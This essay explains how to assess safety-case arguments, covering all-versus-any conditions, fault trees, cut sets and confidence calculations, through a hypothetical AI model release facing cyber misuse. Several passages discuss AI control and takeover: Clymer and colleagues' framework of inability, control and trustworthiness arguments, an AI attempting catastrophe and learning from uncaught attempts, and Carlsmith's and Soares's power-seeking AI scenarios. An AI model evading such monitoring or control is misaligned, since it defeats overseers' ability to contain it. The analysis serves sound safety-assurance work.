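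Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other." In their view, testing removes some concerns about the claim and static analysis removes others, and reviewers should accept the claim only if they judge both sound. The step also has a side condition that testing and analysis together are enough. If the analysis fails, the concerns that only it removed come back, and nobody has argued that testing alone is enough.

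The example suits their view, because the engineers added the analysis only after finding the tests inadequate. If the tests had been adequate, losing the analysis would have left a good argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would still stop the assessment here, since their method treats a claim as unsupported when reviewers cannot accept one of its subclaims. But they say the assessment pauses while the developer examines and corrects the case. The developer could correct it by deleting the static analysis and arguing that the tests are enough by themselves. So the strict reading still allows the developer to rely on the tests alone, provided the developer justifies doing so.

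Cyra and Górski recognise alternative arguments, and so do Guiochet and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method by Ayoub and colleagues that also allows for them. Guiochet and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system is fit for use, supported by conclusive tests and by formal verification (a mathematical check that a program meets its specification). They argue that someone with no confidence in the tests could still have some confidence in the claim, because formal verification supports it independently.

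This seems right about evidence. Discovering a fault in the analysis tool does not undo what the tests showed. Bloomfield and Rushby's own way of measuring confidence reflects this, because they count a concern as removed if either line removes it. They acknowledge that they join subclaims with "and" in the logic but use "or" to combine the removed concerns when they measure confidence. They defend this by saying that the tasks are separate. They first use logic to decide whether the argument is sound, and then use probability to measure how strongly to believe the conclusion of a sound argument.

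Bloomfield and Rushby have a good reason to check an argument's logic before measuring confidence in it. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods of measuring confidence and constructed cases with many subclaims, such as nineteen strong ones and one very weak one. Most of the methods still gave high confidence in the overall claim. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own formulas would do the same, and they rely on the logical check to reject the argument first.

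Cyra and Górski's method provides a different protection. If the developer has labelled the twenty subclaims as a necessary and sufficient list, a single weak subclaim sharply reduces support for the claim. But the developer chooses the label, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to choose a lenient label. Reviewers therefore need to check the label as carefully as the evidence.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the argument is sound as written, while the others ask how much support the claim still has when part of the argument fails. The fault in the analysis tool may make the argument unsound as written but still leave the claim well supported.

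They do disagree about what should happen next. On the permissive view, a reviewer can lower her confidence and still approve the system if that confidence is above the threshold. On the strict view, the developer has to revise the argument before the system can be approved. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, take a similar approach to repairing an argument. When a premise fails, the assessor reassesses the argument that uses it, then any argument that relies on that one, and so on upward. They call the whole argument cogent only if every part of it is.

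The strict procedure is safer for decisions with serious consequences, because a developer who presents two lines of support together may never have argued that either is enough alone. But the strict procedure can cause pointless delay when the failed condition contributed little. If the developer states in advance that each line is enough alone, and gives reasons that reviewers accept, the two procedures should usually lead to the same decision.

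### Working through the list

To find out what each condition does, a reviewer can start by writing down the exact claim. In the release example, "no unacceptable cyber risk" can be true even if some misuse occurs, but a single case of misuse would disprove the claim that nobody could ever misuse the model.

The reviewer then asks which doubt each condition removes. Holloway and Wasson count a premise as relevant if believing it makes the conclusion at least a little more likely. They also recommend looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the four conditions, the doubts are roughly these:

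- C1 (little help to attackers): the model might be able to give attackers serious help.
- C2 (refusals and filters): users might get that help through the service.
- C3 (detection and withdrawal of access): misuse that gets past the filters might continue.
- C4 (protection of the weights): a thief might run a copy with no filters or monitoring.

If nobody can name a doubt that a condition removes, it is probably a duty or an idle premise.

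Next, the reviewer deletes one condition at a time, restoring it before deleting another. Suppose that C1 alone implies the claim, since a model that gives attackers little help poses little cyber risk however people use it. Suppose also that the engineer at the meeting was right that C2, C3 and C4 together imply the claim. Then the claim still follows when any single condition is deleted. Without C1 it follows from the other three, and without C2, C3 or C4 it follows from C1.

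The developer cannot drop all four conditions, or even certain pairs. If C1 and C4 are both missing, the argument does not cover a thief who runs a copy of the model. So the reviewer also has to delete conditions in pairs and larger groups to find the minimal sufficient sets. Here, one is {C1} and the other is {C2, C3, C4}, or a smaller set if C2 and C3 can replace each other, which depends on the hazards. If they cannot, the rule is "C1, or all of C2, C3 and C4". Since the team cannot establish C1, the developer then needs all three of the others, even though the argument does not require all four conditions.

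The reviewer should also suppose that each condition in turn is false, because this can reveal problems that deleting the condition does not. If C1 is false, the model can give attackers serious help, and it might help them get around the filters or break into the servers that hold its weights. The evidence for C2 and C4 would then be weaker than it looked if it was based on less capable attackers.

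Finally, the reviewer marks the side conditions, such as the assumptions that the four conditions cover every serious cyber risk from the release and that the public will get the version of the model that the developer tested. However the list is read, the developer cannot drop an assumption that the remaining argument still uses.

Some methods have treated side conditions as one more contribution to total confidence. Graydon and Holloway found that in a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that a system was safe depended very little on whether its list of hazards was complete. When they reduced confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. An argument that engineers have dealt with every hazard on the list gives little reason to think the system is safe if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

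A side condition may apply to only one line of support. Cyra and Górski argue that the information their health system receives from medical devices, questionnaires and product codes is valid, partly by assuming that patients tell the truth. In their method, losing all confidence in that assumption reduces confidence in the conclusion from high to low. But lying on a questionnaire does not change a blood-pressure reading, so attaching the assumption to the questionnaires would be more precise. Likewise, the assumption that the developer's break-in exercises resemble real attacks is necessary only where the developer relies on their results. If the developer stops relying on C1, it can drop that assumption too, unless the case for the filters uses the same exercises.

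## Checking each hazard against its safeguards

Whether C2 and C3 can replace each other depends on what each is meant to prevent. A hazard is a way the system could cause harm, and a safeguard is a condition that, if true, prevents that harm. By this definition, C1 is also a safeguard.

Suppose a house has two locks on the front door and one on the back, and any one lock is enough to keep a burglar from opening its door. The owner has to secure both doors, because a burglar needs only one way in, but she can leave one of the front locks undone. The right reading is therefore "all" for the doors and "any" for the locks on the front door.

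In many safety cases, the developer has to cover every hazard, but one adequate safeguard may be enough for each one. If two filters each stop only half of all misuse, and the remaining risk is acceptable only when both are working, then neither filter is adequate alone. The developer should treat them as a single safeguard with two required parts.

### Describing safety and describing failure

Let F1 and F2 stand for "this front lock is fastened" and B for "the back lock is fastened". The house is secure if

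(F1 or F2) and B

Two rules of logic, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, show when this formula is false:

- "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "(not p) or (not q)".
- "not (p or q)" is equivalent to "(not p) and (not q)".

By the first rule, the house is insecure if "F1 or F2" is false or if B is false. By the second, "F1 or F2" is false only if both front locks are undone. So the house is insecure if

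(not F1 and not F2) or not B

Restating a condition for safety as a condition for failure turns every "and" into an "or", and every "or" into an "and". For example, "every door must be secure" and "any open door lets a burglar in" express the same rule, although one uses "every" and the other "any". Reviewers who disagree about whether a list means "all" or "any" should first check that one isn't describing safety while the other describes failure.

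Engineers draw the failure version as a fault tree. The event they want to avoid is at the top, and gates connect it to the basic events at the bottom that could contribute to it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while for an OR gate any one of them is enough. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) wrote for NASA, also covers success trees, which are the logical complement of fault trees and can be converted to and from them using De Morgan's laws.

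Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). Engineers can study the structure of a tree by itself or add probabilities to it. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from further numerical risk analysis, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

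### Cut sets and path sets

A cut set is a group of basic events that together make the top event occur. It is minimal if removing any member leaves a group that no longer makes the top event occur. The house has two minimal cut sets: the back lock being undone, and both front locks being undone. The second is minimal despite being larger, because a burglar who finds only one front lock undone cannot get in.

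*CutSets for ETA and FTA* defines a path set as a group of basic events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The minimal path sets for the house are {F1, B} and {F2, B}, since fastening either pair of locks secures both doors.

In an engineer's fault tree, the top event is usually a physical failure. In a fault tree for a safety case, the top event can be that the argument no longer establishes its claim, and each basic event is that one of the argument's conditions is false. A minimal cut set is then a minimal set of conditions whose joint failure defeats the case, and a minimal path set is a minimal set of conditions that are together sufficient to establish the claim.

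Each kind of set determines the other. A path set must contain at least one member of every cut set, because otherwise all the members of some cut set could fail while the path set held. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, has an example with two minimal cut sets of two events each that share no events. Choosing one event from each gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal path sets. People can find the sets in a small tree by inspection, but large trees need an algorithm.

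Small cut sets point to weak spots, as *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes. The smallest have one member, like the back lock, whose failure is enough by itself. But Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that several likely, almost harmless events in combination are often a greater threat to safety than one rare, serious event.

This reasoning assumes that satisfying another condition never makes the system less safe. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* leaves out "non-coherent" trees, which break that assumption. A safety case can break it too. For example, the records a developer keeps to detect misuse might help a thief who steals them. The developer should then add the theft of those records to its list of hazards.

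### Solving the four-condition example

Suppose that the release has two hazards, misuse through the product and misuse of stolen weights. Suppose also that the conditions cover them as follows:

| Hazard | C1: little help to attackers | C2: refusals and filters | C3: detection and withdrawal of access | C4: protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the product | covers | covers | covers | does not cover |
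| Misuse of stolen weights | covers | does not cover | does not cover | covers |

Each row needs at least one condition that covers it, so the claim holds if

(C1 or C2 or C3) and (C1 or C4)

If C1 is true, both halves are true. If C1 is false, the first half needs C2 or C3 and the second needs C4. The formula therefore simplifies to

C1 or ((C2 or C3) and C4)

The minimal sufficient sets are {C1}, {C2, C4} and {C3, C4}. Applying De Morgan's laws to the first version of the formula gives the minimal cut sets, {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C4}. If all the conditions in the first cut set fail, misuse through the product is uncovered. If both conditions in the second fail, stolen weights are uncovered.

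No single failure defeats this argument, so the reviewer asked for more than it needs by insisting on all four conditions. But the team cannot establish C1, and removing C1 from the cut sets leaves {C2, C3} and {C4}. The argument now holds if either C2 or C3 fails, but not if both fail or if C4 fails. Since the evidence for C2, C3 and C4 is good, the argument for release succeeds without C1.

Counting conditions would give the wrong answer here, since C2 and C4 are enough but C2 and C3 are not.

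The answer also depends on how finely the developer divides the hazards. Suppose filters stop a user who asks for an attack in a single request but miss one who spreads the work over many harmless-looking requests. Suppose monitoring catches the second user but acts too late to stop the first. Misuse through the product is then two hazards. C2 covers one and C3 covers the other, so the rule is again "C1, or all of C2, C3 and C4". A reviewer who accepts "misuse through the product" as one hazard should ask whether each safeguard covers all of it.

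### Adding confidence

Suppose an assessor has confidence 0.7 in C1, 0.8 in C2, 0.6 in C3 and 0.9 in C4. These figures are invented, and the calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change her confidence in the others. If the claim needed all four conditions, she would multiply:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.302

If any one condition were enough, the argument would fail only if all four were false:

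1 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.998

For the actual structure, she can work outward from the innermost brackets. Her confidence that C2 or C3 holds is 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92. Her confidence that C4 holds as well is 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.828. The argument fails only if C1 is false and this alternative to C1 fails too, so her confidence in the whole is

1 − (0.3 × 0.172) = 0.948

The same evidence therefore gives 0.302, 0.998 or 0.948, depending only on how she reads the list. If she reads it as "all", she would reject a fairly strong case. Reading it as "any" would lead her to put her doubt at 0.0024, less than a twentieth of the correct 0.0516.

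Multiplying her confidence for each hazard slightly understates her confidence that both are covered, because both depend on C1. If one has a safeguard, the other is more likely to have one too. Her confidence that something covers misuse through the product is 1 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.976, and for stolen weights it is 1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.97. Multiplying these gives 0.947.

Her doubt comes from two cut sets. The chance that C1 and C4 are both false is 0.03, and the chance that C1, C2 and C3 are all false is 0.024. Their sum, 0.054, double-counts the 0.0024 chance that all four are false, so her total doubt is 0.0516. Theft of the weights is the larger problem, even though C4 is the condition she trusts most. Raising her confidence in C4 from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce her total doubt to 0.038, while raising her confidence in C3 from 0.6 to 0.8 would reduce it only to 0.041.

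All of this assumes that the list of hazards is complete. An attacker might, for instance, take over the product's connection to a customer's computer. Even a model with no hacking skill of its own could allow that, so C1 would not cover it. If the assessor has confidence 0.95 that the two listed hazards are the only serious ones, and this is independent of the rest, her confidence in the whole argument is

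0.948 × 0.95 = 0.901

Her doubt has almost doubled, from 0.052 to 0.099. Every minimal sufficient set includes the side condition that the hazard list is complete, and the failure of that condition is a minimal cut set on its own. However good the safeguards become, her confidence in this argument cannot exceed 0.95 unless she becomes more confident that the list is complete. If the regulator requires 0.98, the developer should look for missing hazards before it improves another filter.

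### A framework built from failure modes

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described how an AI developer could build a safety case in this way. They based their framework on methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list how the parts of a system could fail and what would follow. The framework has six steps:

1. Describe the AI systems, the people and software around them, and the proposed deployment.
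2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the developer's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders will not steal the weights without help from the AI.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems, such as a model together with a second model that monitors its outputs.
5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
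6. Assess whether several subsystems could cause one together.

The developer has to rule out every outcome on the list, whether it comes from one subsystem or several, so these parts of the argument are joined by "and". The alternatives for ruling out an outcome are much the same four kinds of argument that Buhl and colleagues list. Clymer and colleagues illustrate them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant who cannot walk (inability) or be in jail (control). He may be able to steal the diamond but firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or the owner may have hired a security service and have good reason to believe its manager, who says the diamond is safe (deference). In the AI version of deference, the manager is an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

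A developer that cannot make an inability argument can turn to control, which means restricting what the AI systems can do and showing that they and their users cannot get around the restrictions. If control is not enough, the developer can try to show that the systems are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for two of these alternatives, control and trustworthiness arguments, because someone who stole a model could remove the restrictions or retrain it. Inability arguments are supposed to hold even if the developer published the model. In one of their short examples, AI systems are likely to be safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if the developer secures their weights and monitors their actions well enough. This has nearly the same form as "C1 or (C3 and C4)".

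Even an inability argument may depend on security. Outsiders may find new ways to get more capability out of a model after its release. Clymer and colleagues say the developer must either show that the model falls well short of being dangerous or monitor these advances and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy. If the case for C1 relies on withdrawal, {C1} is no longer sufficient, and every sufficient set must include C4. The rule is then "C4, and at least one of C1, C2 and C3".

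A developer who defers to AI advisers must show that they are honest as well as competent. One way to do this is to argue that they are trustworthy. If the methods for judging trustworthiness turn out to be unreliable, both the trustworthiness argument and the deference argument may fail.

Clymer and colleagues also rate the maximum strength of each kind of argument. A "strong" argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level by itself, so it can form a sufficient set alone. A "moderate" one could do so only in combination with others of similar strength, and a "weak" one only adds supporting evidence.

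They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as strong but expected them to stop working as models improved. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that the tests are meant to rule out. So a developer may meet a sufficient set of conditions for one model but not for the next, even if no safeguard has gotten worse.

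Clymer and colleagues divide the hazard of an AI system pursuing a catastrophe by itself into two parts. The system has to make a competent attempt, and an attempt has to succeed before the developer catches one. The developer can show that the risk is small by showing that either part is unlikely. They assume that the developer shuts everything down after the first clear attempt it sees. If each attempt independently has probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being caught, the probability that a success comes first is *s*/(*s* + *c*), which is 5% with invented values of 1% for *s* and 19% for *c*. Clymer and colleagues caution that attempts would not really be independent, because a system that fails without being caught may learn something that helps it next time.

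The framework depends heavily on a complete list of failures, and Clymer and colleagues accept that the people searching for ways the system could cause harm will miss some. They recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. These experts would have a reason to look for hazards that the developer left out, so the risk case would directly test the side condition with the 0.95 ceiling.

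### Arguments that AI will cause a disaster

An argument for risk reverses the pattern. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk model conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions at once and disjunctive if any of several conditions would cause it. The entry's example of the first kind is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who gave six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

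1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
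5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

All six premises must be true for this argument to work, so a critic can answer it by refuting one. Halving the probability of any premise halves the product of all six probabilities. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument as six ways to avoid the disaster, any of which would be enough, and estimates about a 95% chance that at least one happens.

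Refuting a premise does not show that AI is safe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because they could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise.

Carlsmith also worries that the number of premises affects the overall probability. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. His shorter version has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he tried to keep his figures consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

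Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposite view, that a failure in any one of three groups of conditions can lead to ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he puts the chance of ruin above 90% within the lifetimes of people now living. For humanity to survive, he argues, the state of the world has to allow someone to use AGI to make things good, researchers have to solve the technical problem of aligning it with what people want, and the organisation that builds it has to make sound decisions.

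A critic must do more to rebut this argument than Carlsmith's, in which the product falls to zero if any one premise is certainly false. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three groups had an independent 50% chance of going right. The chance that all three would go right is 12.5%. Completely solving the technical problem would raise it only to 25%, because either of the other two groups could still lead to disaster.

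Soares treats his routes as partly connected. He says a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor international coordination. He also thinks the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, though he sees few signs of such competence. His argument therefore has some of the mixed structure of the release example, where one condition can sometimes make up for another.

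A critic can also look for an assumption that all the routes share. In a comment on Soares's essay, titotal objected that the essay rests on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If every route needs that premise, refuting it would block them all, just as C1 covers both hazards in the release example.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this harder by arguing for a closely related claim, that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. The essay argues that such an AI could have many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough. A critic who wants to close every route by denying that such an AI could quickly outperform humans would have to show that none of these advantages is enough.

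## Calculating confidence when every condition is needed

If the filters and monitoring each stop a different kind of misuse through the product, a developer that cannot establish C1 needs all of C2, C3 and C4. The assessor in the release example had confidence 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 in these three conditions. Her confidence that all three hold also depends on whether one being true makes the others more or less likely.

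### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

For any two conditions A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. A third condition adds a third factor:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the chain rule. It holds however the conditions affect one another, but the assessor has to estimate each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If the conditions are independent, that assumption makes no difference to her estimates, and she can use the simpler product rule:

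P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

For C2, C3 and C4, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432.

Independence is doubtful if one team looks after the filters, the monitoring and the servers. Good filters would then suggest that the team is competent, and so that its monitoring is good too. Suppose the assessor would raise her confidence in C3 from 0.6 to 0.7 if she learned that C2 was true, and her confidence in C4 from 0.9 to 0.95 if she learned that C2 and C3 were both true. The chain rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.532. But the team may have a fixed budget, so that spending more on filters leaves less for monitoring. If learning that C2 is true would lower her confidence in C3 to 0.55 and leave C4 at 0.9, the result is 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.396.

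An assessor who cannot estimate these effects can still calculate limits. "All three hold" is false if C2 is false, or C3 is false, or C4 is false. The probability that at least one of several things is the case is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So

doubt in the whole ≤ doubt in C2 + doubt in C3 + doubt in C4

Here the doubts add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, so confidence in the whole is at least 0.3. This "sum of doubts" limit holds whether or not the conditions are independent. Confidence is exactly 0.3 only when no two conditions could fail together, because then none of the doubts overlap. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is 0.

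The upper limit is 0.6, the confidence in C3, the least certain condition, because all three conditions can be true only if C3 is. The assessor's figure must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever she thinks about the team and its budget.

When the doubts are small, the product is very close to the lower limit. For two conditions with doubts *d* and *e*, the product is (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) = 1 − *d* − *e* + *de*. The lower limit is 1 − *d* − *e*, which omits only the last term, and that term is 0.0001 when both doubts are 0.01.

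### Seven components and a seven-day deadline

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both calculations to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse. The developer argues that its system lacks the ability to help attackers. The developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody yet understands, so it relies on a quick response to those. In the example, no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. The developer therefore claims, as described earlier, that it can take the system offline within seven days, and supports this with the three subclaims about detection, revision and withdrawal.

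Each subclaim rests on evidence and on a side condition about that evidence. For the third subclaim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side condition is that the test represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues include a defeater here, evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. The three pairs make six components. The seventh is a side condition for the whole step, that the three activities follow one another without delay.

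The table's evidence figures are illustrative ones from Barrett and colleagues. The last column gives the confidence that Bloomfield and Rushby report in each subclaim for the example, and the figures for the side conditions are calculated by division.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Side condition | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
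| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The doubts in these six components add up to 1.3, so the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of 0 even without the seventh. This means only that the figures alone do not rule out that it is certain that at least one component will fail, not that the developer will miss the deadline. The product for the three subclaims is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, or about 0.2 with the seventh component included. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product needs it.

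They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. No component can be below 0.95, and if one is at 0.95, the other six have to be certain. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the two methods give

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. The fragment is only a small part of a safety case. A case with fifty independent, necessary components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

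Barrett and colleagues think that developers would find 99.3% extremely hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future. They also tried to estimate how likely various objections to the safety case were to hold up. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them after feedback, but replaced the experts with language models. The models gave a probability of 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down. These objections bear directly on the first and third subclaims. Over ten runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, which is fairly consistent but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

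Many people who work on safety cases distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Reading the fragment as a chain

Barrett and colleagues thought that the product might be inaccurate because the three activities could share a budget, a team and research findings. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby replied that the product is exact for this fragment because the subclaims form a sequence. The five days for revision start when somebody detects an attack, and the one day for withdrawal starts when the revised safety case no longer supports its top-level claim. On this reading, 81% is the confidence in revision given detection, and 56% is the confidence in withdrawal given the first two steps. The chain rule multiplies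 these figures, so the result is again 0.218, but it no longer depends on independence.

The result is exact if the assessor arrived at 81% by imagining a developer that had just detected a novel attack within a day. The phrase "within five days of detection" doesn't show that she did, because it only sets when the five days begin. A developer that detects an attack that quickly is probably well organised, so she might give it 90% for revision. If she was thinking of an average developer instead, 81% would be too low for the chain.

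The product is also exact only for the claim that every step meets its own deadline. The developer can take two days on detection and still finish within seven by revising the safety case faster. If the probability that one step runs late and the others make up the time were 0.1, confidence in the seven-day claim would be 0.218 + 0.1 = 0.318. The product is therefore a lower limit on confidence in the seven-day claim, even when every conditional figure is right.

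For more complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian belief networks. These are diagrams in which each arrow shows that one uncertain fact affects the probability of another, with a table of probabilities for each fact. In their software testing example, an error in the specification can make both the program and the test oracle wrong, and whether the program passes its tests depends on both. The assessor gives the oracle a 95% chance of being right if the specification is correct but only 2% if it is not, so a single figure for the oracle would not be enough. The diagram of a safety case does not show these relations, so a person has to work them out before software can produce the network. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the probabilities in their example, and they think the main benefit of a network is seeing how changes to one figure affect the others.

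### Whether a more thorough case should score lower

Whether assessors multiply their confidence in each condition or sum their doubts, every added condition that is less than certain lowers the overall confidence. Barrett and colleagues object that a safety case may have more claims because it is more thorough, so its developer would get a lower score for doing better work. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier suggested that assessors could raise the result by hand to credit smaller and better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues answer that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

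Sometimes the lower score is right. In the release example, the assessor's confidence fell from 0.948 to 0.901 when she accounted for the assumption that the hazard list was complete. The argument had always depended on that assumption, but the first figure left out the doubt about it. A developer that omits its assumptions gets a higher score only because the calculation excludes such doubts.

Splitting one claim into smaller ones is different, because the parts together are equivalent to the original. If an assessor has confidence 0.9 in a claim and divides it into five independent parts that she trusts equally, she should have about 0.979 in each, since 0.979⁵ is about 0.9. But she may give each part 0.95 because that feels high for a small claim, and 0.95⁵ is only 0.774. Carlsmith had the same worry about the six premises of his argument. The product rule is correct in both cases, and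 the inconsistency is in the assessor's estimates. She can check for it by estimating the whole claim directly and comparing that estimate with the product.

A developer may also add a second line of support for a claim that the first line was meant to establish alone. The claim does not need both, so a rule for conditions that are all necessary does not apply.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They say that both give very low figures for the top-level claim and that the results hardly depend on the structure of the argument. The second objection applies only when an argument contains alternatives or splits into separate cases. If every item is necessary, the score should be the same whether the developer arranges twelve items in one row or in three groups of four.

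They still think multiplication is the right method for a chain such as the seven-day response. They also recommend using both calculations to supplement other methods, since reviewers can use an unusually low result to find a weak claim or an argument with very many claims.

### Averaging over separate parts

For arguments that divide the ground into separate parts, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. In their example, the developer divides the possible situations into three: the first hazard arises alone, the second hazard arises alone, or something else happens, such as both arising together. The assessor associates 60% of the risk with the first situation, 30% with the second and 10% with the third. Her confidence that the system is safe in each is 90%, 95% and 80%. Her overall confidence is

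(0.6 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.80) = 0.905

The step has a side condition that the three situations do not overlap and together cover every case. If she is 99% confident in that, the result falls to 89.6%.

The formula comes from the law of total probability. If exactly one of several situations will arise, the probability of a claim equals the probability of each situation times the probability of the claim in that situation, added up over all the situations. The weights must therefore be the probabilities of the situations and add up to 1.

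Whether the average is appropriate depends on what the system will face. Suppose a rescue robot has one mission, in which exactly one of the three situations will arise, and nobody knows which. The average is then correct, and the robot has a 90.5% chance of getting through the mission safely.

Now suppose the robot will work for ten years and meet all three situations many times. To be safe throughout, it must be safe in each of them. If the three are independent, confidence in this is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684. Without assuming independence, the confidence must be between 0.65, which is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, and 0.80, the confidence for the third situation. The average of 0.905 is above this range, so no assumption about how the conditions are related could justify it. The problem is general because a weighted average is never below the smallest probability, and the probability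 that all the conditions hold is never above it.

A public AI service is closer to the second robot. Many people use it, so the developer should expect someone to try each kind of misuse on the list. If the claim is that none of these poses an unacceptable risk, the assessor needs the joint probability.

An average can still measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. If 60% of harmful requests concern phishing, 30% malware and 10% network intrusion, and the model refuses 90%, 95% and 80% of them respectively, it refuses 90.5% of all harmful requests. This does not establish 90.5% confidence that the model is acceptably safe, because the intrusion requests it answers may lead to most of the harm.

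Bloomfield and Rushby describe the weights as shares of the "concerns" about a claim, where a concern is a possible situation in which the claim is false. The average measures how much of the total concern the evidence has removed. This is a useful measure of progress, but it equals the probability of the claim only if the weights cover everything that could happen and at most one of the situations can be real.

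### Counterexamples to averaging

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for cases in which published methods gave implausible results, and found them for nine of the twelve methods they examined. They built these cases from the proponents' own examples wherever they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the methods.

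One of these methods takes an equally weighted average over hazards. In Graydon and Holloway's version of its example, a system has 21 hazards. The evidence against each of the first twenty scores 0.8 and the evidence against the last scores 0.815, for an average of 0.801. They suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the program that checked the proof for one hazard, so the proof does not show what it was meant to. The score for that hazard falls to 0.05, but the average falls only to 0.765, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. If the scores were probabilities and the system needed protection from every hazard, confidence in its safety could not be higher than 0.05.

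The average also changes when the developer describes the same hazards differently. If the developer merges nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, the average is taken over three scores (0.8, 0.05 and 0.815) and falls from 0.765 to 0.555, even though the system and the evidence are the same. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079 for this case, apparently because they divided the sum of the three scores by 21 instead of 3. The correct figure shows a smaller drop, but a developer could still raise its score by splitting the hazards it has handled well into several.

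Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler case of the same kind. Two subclaims with confidence 95% and 50% have an average confidence of 72.5%. If the developer replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the doubtful one. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because arguments of this type usually divide in a natural way and the smaller subclaims would have different levels of confidence. For instance, if a developer divided the results of a test campaign into ten parts, each part would support less confidence than the whole campaign did.

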